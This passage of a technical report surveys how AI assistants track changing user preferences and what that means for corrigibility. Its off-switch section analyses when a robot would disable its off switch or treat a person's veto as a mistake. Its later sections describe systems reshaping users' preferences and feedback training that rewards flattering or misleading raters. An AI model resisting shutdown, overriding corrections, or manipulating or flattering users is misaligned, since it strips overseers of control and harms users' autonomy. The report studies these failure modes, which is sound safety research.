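*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. One test checks whether an assistant mistakes role-play for fact. For example, if a middle-aged professional once played the part of a student, the assistant shouldn't put the student's details in the professional's CV. GPT-4.1 mini passed 26% of cases without a memory tool, and at most 22.4% with any of the seven memory tools tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, passing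 83.6% without a memory tool.

The tools also stored far too much. EverMemOS captured 93% of the memories that human annotators had listed, but only 5% of what it stored matched the list. Mem0 was the most selective, with 45% of its entries matching. The annotators may have missed some true entries, but a tool that saves nearly everything can easily record a remark about today as a lasting fact about the person.

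AlpsBench also tests how well models update a list of memories. GPT-5.2 wrote a new conversation for each user, and the tested model had to keep, add or change entries in the list. GPT-5.2 also got the best score, 0.779, where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators' list, but it may have found its own conversations easier to interpret. Two human annotators matched each other at 0.844, so the best score was fairly close to human agreement. The scores combine all three actions, so they don't show how well models changed entries when that was needed.

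A direct test of overreaction could have two simulated users make the same remark, one because of a lasting change in preference and the other because of a bad day. The test would check whether the assistant kept both possibilities open until the users' later conversations began to differ.

### Keeping several hypotheses about the user

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) aims to keep several possibilities open by describing the user with five hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details", and giving each a weight. When the user picks one of several replies, a language model scores every reply under every hypothesis. The multinomial logit turns these scores into choice probabilities, which HyperTrace uses to update the weights with the same formula as for a list of user types.

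If several hypotheses become too similar, HyperTrace merges them and fills the freed places with hypotheses about something new, so it can add preferences missing from its original hypothesis space.

The weights aren't a true posterior. The language model's scores may be inaccurate, and HyperTrace can rewrite a hypothesis after each choice while keeping the weight from the earlier wording. Evidence for "likes short answers" can then count toward "likes short answers about cooking", even though it may not support that narrower hypothesis.

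At the end of a session, HyperTrace blends the weights into a long-term memory:

$$p_{\text{new}}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}}(h) + \alpha\,w(h), \qquad \alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-H}.$$

In this formula, $w(h)$ is the weight of hypothesis $h$ at the end of the session, $n$ is the number of informative choices in the session, and $H$ measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when all five weights are equal. The formula discounts the past more heavily after a decisive session. If three choices leave one hypothesis with 80% of the weight and the others with 5% each, $\alpha$ is 0.68, and a hypothesis that had 10% in memory and 80% in the session rises to 58%. Such a fast response would suit a real change in preference but would be a mistake after one unusual evening. HyperTrace labels memories by topic, which limits the damage if that evening's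 choices were about a subject the user rarely raises.

HyperTrace's main protection against overreacting is a filter that runs before each update and skips greetings, typing errors and other turns that reveal little about lasting preferences. Such turns made up 49% of those in PRISM, the dataset of real ratings also used to test PEARL. Without the filter, HyperTrace's accuracy at predicting the user's choices after 20 turns fell from 61% to 51%. This is some of the best available evidence that treating every remark as informative does harm, though the harm here was less accurate prediction in general, rather than a mistaken belief that the user's preferences had changed.

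With the filter, HyperTrace did better than the strongest alternative, a running summary of the user's preferences, which reached 54%. On simulated users from another dataset, HyperTrace reached 38% and the summary 30%. Each comparison used 50 users. The tests included new sessions and changes of topic, but no known case in which a user replaced one lasting preference with another. HyperTrace also needs the user to choose between replies, so it couldn't learn from a passing mention of a new job, which HorizonBench requires.

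### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian learner

Another approach is to train the language model itself to update. Qiu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. But the user's preference never changes in the flight-booking task, as Tsvilodub and colleagues describe it, so the task doesn't test whether the trained model can follow a change.

Training a language model to imitate a fixed-preference learner may discourage it from noticing a changed preference, because a perfect imitator would be just as slow to revise its estimates. A program like Yu and Cohen's dynamic model, paired with simulated users whose preferences sometimes change, would be a better teacher.

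Li and colleagues suggest that future work could train models on data from the HorizonBench generator, which records when and why each preference changed. The trained model would also learn the generator's assumptions. In that data, a life event has a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences, and the new preference is always clearly different from the old one. If real preferences change less often or more gradually, the model would learn to infer changes that hadn't happened.

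## Acting on an estimate that may be out of date

In most of the examples so far, the assistant's estimate did not affect what evidence it received about the user. When an assistant acts on its estimate, it influences that evidence, and sometimes what the user comes to want.

### When the assistant shows only what it expects the user to like

Suppose the assistant answers each question with either a short or a long answer, and the user marks it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assistant estimates the probability of satisfaction separately for each length, starting from a flat prior. After 100 ratings of each length, the user has marked 80 short answers and 20 long ones satisfactory, so the estimates are 0.79 and 0.21. From then on, the assistant always shows the length with the higher estimate.

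Now suppose the user's taste broadens. Long answers would now satisfy them 95% of the time, and short ones still satisfy them 80% of the time. The assistant keeps showing short answers and gets the same ratings as before, so it never detects the change. Bayes' rule can't help, because a good rating for a short answer is equally probable whether or not the user has come to like long ones.

If the user's tastes swap instead, so that short answers satisfy them 20% of the time and long ones 80%, the ratings do get worse. But the estimate for long answers stays at 0.21 because the assistant isn't showing any, and the estimate for short answers falls only slowly towards 0.20. On average, the assistant shows more than 10,000 short answers before it tries a long one. If it showed a long answer at random one time in ten, the two estimates would cross after about 330 answers. While the old taste lasts,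 though, this would mean about six fewer satisfactory answers per hundred.

Discounting helps with the swap. With a discount factor of 0.95 on both tallies, the estimate for the length that the assistant never shows returns to the prior mean of 0.5, and the estimate for short answers falls below 0.5 about 14 answers after the swap. But discounting doesn't help when the user's taste broadens, because the estimate for short answers stays near 0.77. To discover that the user now likes the other length too, the assistant needs a reason to try options it's unsure about, such as the exploration bonus in PEARL.

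Sometimes a system can't use the evidence that would correct its estimate. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study a recommender whose users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. They prove that, in a broad class of cases, the best policy stops exploring after finitely many recommendations. In their example with two user types, the best policy recommends the first category every time and averages 9.55 likes per user, compared with 4.01 for a policy that always picks the category the user is most likely to like next.

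These results assume that a user's type is fixed. If a user of the first type became the second type midway through a session, the next recommendation from the first category would drive them away with probability 0.90, while one from the other category would have kept them with probability 0.81. The system would have no evidence of the change until the user disliked a recommendation and left.

### Random and deterministic selection in PREFER

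*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tested whether some randomness helps a system follow changing tastes. The system writes summaries of product reviews for individual shoppers. It sorts review sentences into themes, such as colour variety or how well a product exfoliates, and estimates how much the shopper cares about each theme. It then selects sentences that match the estimate, has a language model rewrite them as a summary, and receives a score $f$ between 0 and 1.

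Apart from a floor that keeps every weight above zero, the weight $w_k$ on theme $k$ changes as follows:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\, e^{\eta (f-b) z_k}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the share of the summary's source material about theme $k$, $b$ is a running average of recent scores, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the summary covers only the shopper's old theme and gets a bad score, the weight on that theme falls and all the others rise in the same proportion. The score shows that something is wrong but not which theme the shopper now wants. Because $b$ follows recent scores, a long run of bad scores also brings $b$ to their level, and the weights stop moving.

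In the drift test, a simulated shopper's interest moved gradually from one theme to another. Roy and colleagues compared two ways of selecting sentences. Deterministic selection always takes the sentence with the best combination of relevance and novelty. Random selection first adds Gumbel noise to each sentence's score, so it sometimes chooses sentences on less favoured themes. Both matched the shopper's taste less well during the drift. Random selection then recovered, but deterministic selection recovered less, especially in the sentences it chose.

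The paper shows the drift results only as curves, but it gives figures for a separate test whose description doesn't mention drift. The table shows how much updating improved the match between the selected sentences and the shopper's taste, compared with a system that kept its initial estimate. The match is measured by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect.

| Number of themes | Gain with random selection | Gain with deterministic selection |
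|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.297 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.192 |
| 20 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 25 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

With ten themes, deterministic selection gained almost nothing from feedback, but with 15 or more it did about as well as random selection. So deterministic selection can get stuck, but it often doesn't. Randomness also makes results slightly worse when preferences are stable. In another test with such preferences, sentences selected entirely at random scored 0.369 for how well they served the shopper, compared with 0.400 for sentences selected with very little noise.

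PREFER could be slow to notice a late change because, in the schedule that Roy and colleagues describe, both the randomness and the step size shrink as rounds accumulate. That schedule suits a taste that the system only has to learn once. The paper's regret bound allows for drift, but it compares preference estimates only on the summaries that the system showed. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't establish recovery of the true preferences or cover other selections the system could have made. A system stuck on an old theme could therefore satisfy the bound. The drift test used simulated shoppers and scores, so it's unclear how much randomness real shoppers would tolerate.

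### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can also ask before it acts. Suppose it is about to send a report to a colleague on the user's behalf. Not sending it has a value of 0, and the assistant believes that the value $U$ of sending it is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is positive, acting without asking has an expected value of $\mu$. If the user knows the true value and can veto the action, they get $U$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The veto is therefore worth

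$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \mu = \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table shows the result when $\mu = 1$.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the user would veto | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
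| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |

Questions take time and can annoy the user. If each one carries a penalty of 0.01, asking is worthwhile only when the standard deviation is above about 0.58.

The assistant has to use its own stated uncertainty in this calculation. If it reports a standard deviation of 0.2 when 1 would be accurate, it skips a question that would have gained the user a net 0.073. If the user's preference has reversed and the action is now worth about −1, the user loses about 1 every time the assistant acts, while the assistant calculates that asking would gain the user only a hundred-millionth.

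An assistant with a fixed-preference model reaches this point quickly. In the earlier Kalman example without drift, two reports reduce the standard deviation to 0.577. If the estimate stays at 1, the assistant stops asking and never starts again, because its uncertainty can't grow.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is designed to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain about what that utility is. It can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

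The incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the robot's better alternative. If the person always makes the right choice,

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

When the action has a positive expected value, the second term is smaller and equals the value of the veto calculated above. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both the action being good and its being bad. So a robot that is fairly sure the action is good still has no reason to disable its off switch, but the incentive shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

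When the robot has only a tiny incentive to leave its off switch enabled, human mistakes can outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model mistakes with the same logistic rule as before, applied to $U$ with a temperature $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 2% of the time. If the robot's estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting is worth 0.059. If the standard deviation is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.020, so by its own calculation the robot does better if it disables the switch.

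If the small standard deviation is accurate, the robot is right to prefer its own judgement, at least by the standard of the person's utility. If it comes from an out-of-date estimate, the robot treats the person's correct objection as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a more general version of this criticism. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a system tries to serve a person whose reward function it has to learn. Carey presents scenarios in which errors in the system's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

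The earlier assistant that couldn't represent privacy shows how this could happen. Suppose every preference it can represent makes a certain answer worth sending, but the user vetoes the answer because it reveals personal details. In the assistant's model, $P(U<0)$ is zero, so the veto can only be a mistake and waiting has no value. A fixed-preference model has almost the same problem after a hundred consistent choices, because by then it assigns almost no probability to the preferences that would explain the veto.

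*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when an attentive person would request it. Two of them are that the person requests shutdown only when it's needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. An assistant will often not meet the second condition, for example when the user has just read an email that the assistant can't see.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether such agents should treat a shutdown as evidence about what is valuable. One reason they should is that an agent that obeyed every command would stop on the motorway if a toddler told it to. The argument against is that an agent with an outdated or misspecified model ignores the people who are trying to correct it.

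### Whether drift keeps a system deferential

One reply is that an assistant with a good model of change will never become certain enough to stop listening. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a user of type A and −1 to a user of type B. If a fixed model puts the odds at $10^{36}$ to 1 in favour of type A, as in the earlier two-type example, a veto is worth about $10^{-36}$. If a hidden Markov model instead gives the user a 1% chance of switching type before each action, the probability of type B never falls below 1%. The veto is then always worth at least 0.01, which is just enough to justify asking a question.

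The veto is worth more when the action could do more harm. If a type B user would lose 100 from the action, and there is a 1% chance that the user is type B, the veto is worth 0.99, because without it the assistant's best option is to do nothing.

Gradual drift has a similar effect. In the Kalman filter example, suppose the estimate stays at 1, each question carries a penalty of 0.01, and asking both lets the user veto the action and gives the assistant a report, which is its only evidence. After each question, the assistant's uncertainty is too low to justify another, but drift raises it again. With a drift variance of 0.01 per action, the assistant asks before roughly one action in nine. This counts only the benefit to the current action. The answers would also improve later actions, so an assistant that considered that benefit too would ask more often.

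Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, objects to relying on uncertainty in this way and calls the problem *fully updated deference*. A system that defers because the person's response is informative loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from the person. It may still be uncertain, but it will choose the action that it expects to do best on average across the remaining possibilities, and it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

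Drift answers part of the objection, since there is always something new to learn about a person who keeps changing. But an assistant can learn it without accepting a veto. Suppose drift has raised the standard deviation to 1, and the assistant then reads the user's recent messages, which reveal the value of the action with an error variance of 0.04. The standard deviation falls to about 0.2. If the estimate is still 1, the veto is worth a hundred-millionth again, even though the user has had no chance to use it. Drift therefore supports deference only while the assistant can learn something from the user's decision that it can't learn more easily another way.

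The model of drift may also be wrong. If the assistant in the Kalman example assumes a drift variance of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it asks about once every 850 actions instead of every nine. Learning the drift rate from the user's record doesn't necessarily fix this, because the assistant's behaviour shapes the record. The assistant that kept showing short answers saw a satisfaction rate of 80% both before and after the user came to prefer long ones. From that record it would infer that the user's taste hardly changes, and would then have even less reason to try a long answer or ask a question.

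Carey therefore argues for considering systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than of an entire prior and reward model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes one design that doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty. The paper proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of a standard set of requirements for correctability throughout a class of environments with actions for shutting down and for tampering with the reward. Its alternative gives the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards ahead of the task reward. A mistaken estimate of what the user likes then can't outweigh a command to stop, though designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

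### When the system changes what people want

So far, this report has considered only preference changes that the assistant doesn't cause. But an assistant that always gives short answers may make a user less patient with long ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* to model this kind of influence.

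An ordinary Markov decision process describes a situation that changes in response to a system's actions, with a reward $R$ at each step. In the dynamic version, the reward also depends on the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the situation $s_t$ and the cognitive state $\theta_t$. The person may therefore judge the same action differently after the system has influenced them.

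In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, who values each one after that at 100. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his original state. For simplicity, doing nothing is worth 0 here.

One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

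$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a believer and keep him one. By his original standards, the total after ten steps is −1,000.

A more accurate preference model doesn't remove the reward for influencing Bob. Once he is a believer, a model that tracks him perfectly will correctly estimate that he wants conspiracy theories. A model that updates more slowly only delays the reward. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob had ten steps earlier, influencing him becomes worthwhile at the 23rd step instead of the third.

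Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because people click according to what they want at the time. Such a system can change users' preferences without having that as a goal, because those preferences are part of the environment whose behaviour it learns to exploit.

The obvious alternative is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start, $\theta_0$:

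$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

If Bob starts as a sceptic, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a Bob who is still a believer will say he wants to stay one.

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also change that person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, which moves him away from that ambition, and it keeps encouraging him even though his later self values each step at −10.

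The choice of updating rule therefore affects which preferences a system serves. If the system learns an estimate at the start and maximises it on the assumption that preferences don't change, it serves the person's initial preferences. Maximising an up-to-date estimate serves their current preferences, but it also means the system can score higher by changing them.

Changing the planning horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence people either. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob under the real-time objective, because doing so loses 100 units of reward in the first step. But it may show people clickbait, which increases engagement now and makes them trust its recommendations less later. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but it also has time to benefit from slower forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues study a class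 of settings with two possible reward functions, where a person can change permanently from one to the other. They prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the person if the average reward is higher after the change.

### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
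|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at that step | Rewards influence that makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step as the person judges it at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person judged it at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them |
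| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without changing how the person's preferences would have developed | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no possible version of the person thinks worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

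Under final reward, influencing Bob increases the reward even with a single step, because he judges the influence after he has become a believer. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models from human feedback resembles this objective, since people rate responses after reading them. Such training would reward a model for flattering or misleading the people who judge it.

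ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if, in every cognitive state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. From these policies, the system picks one that can't be made better for the person in one state without making it worse for them in another. A tutor could therefore change a student's interests if the student would approve both before and after the change. Bob's sceptical self objects to any conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing.

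The comparison with inaction also has problems. It's hard to say how someone's tastes would have developed without an assistant they've used for years. Inaction can also be harmful, for example if the person wanted help to overcome a damaging habit but would later reject it.

The mathematics alone can't show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the same rewards can describe a case in which influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob hates practising the piano and would rather never start, but would love it once he could play. Many people would want a teacher to encourage him at least a little. The two cases differ in how the change happens and whether Bob has good reasons to endorse it, and the rewards include neither. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's preferences also cover changes to their own preferences, which would capture more of this, although those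 higher-order preferences can change too.

The examples are deliberately small. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often real systems influence people in these ways. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of which wishes should count. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without maximising an objective that is correct in every case.

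Better estimates won't remove the need for those trade-offs. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change the person's reward function. Even a perfect posterior would therefore not determine which of the person's successive preferences the system should serve.

In their opening example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, without having been manipulated, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted then and what she wants now, it still has to decide whether to place the order.
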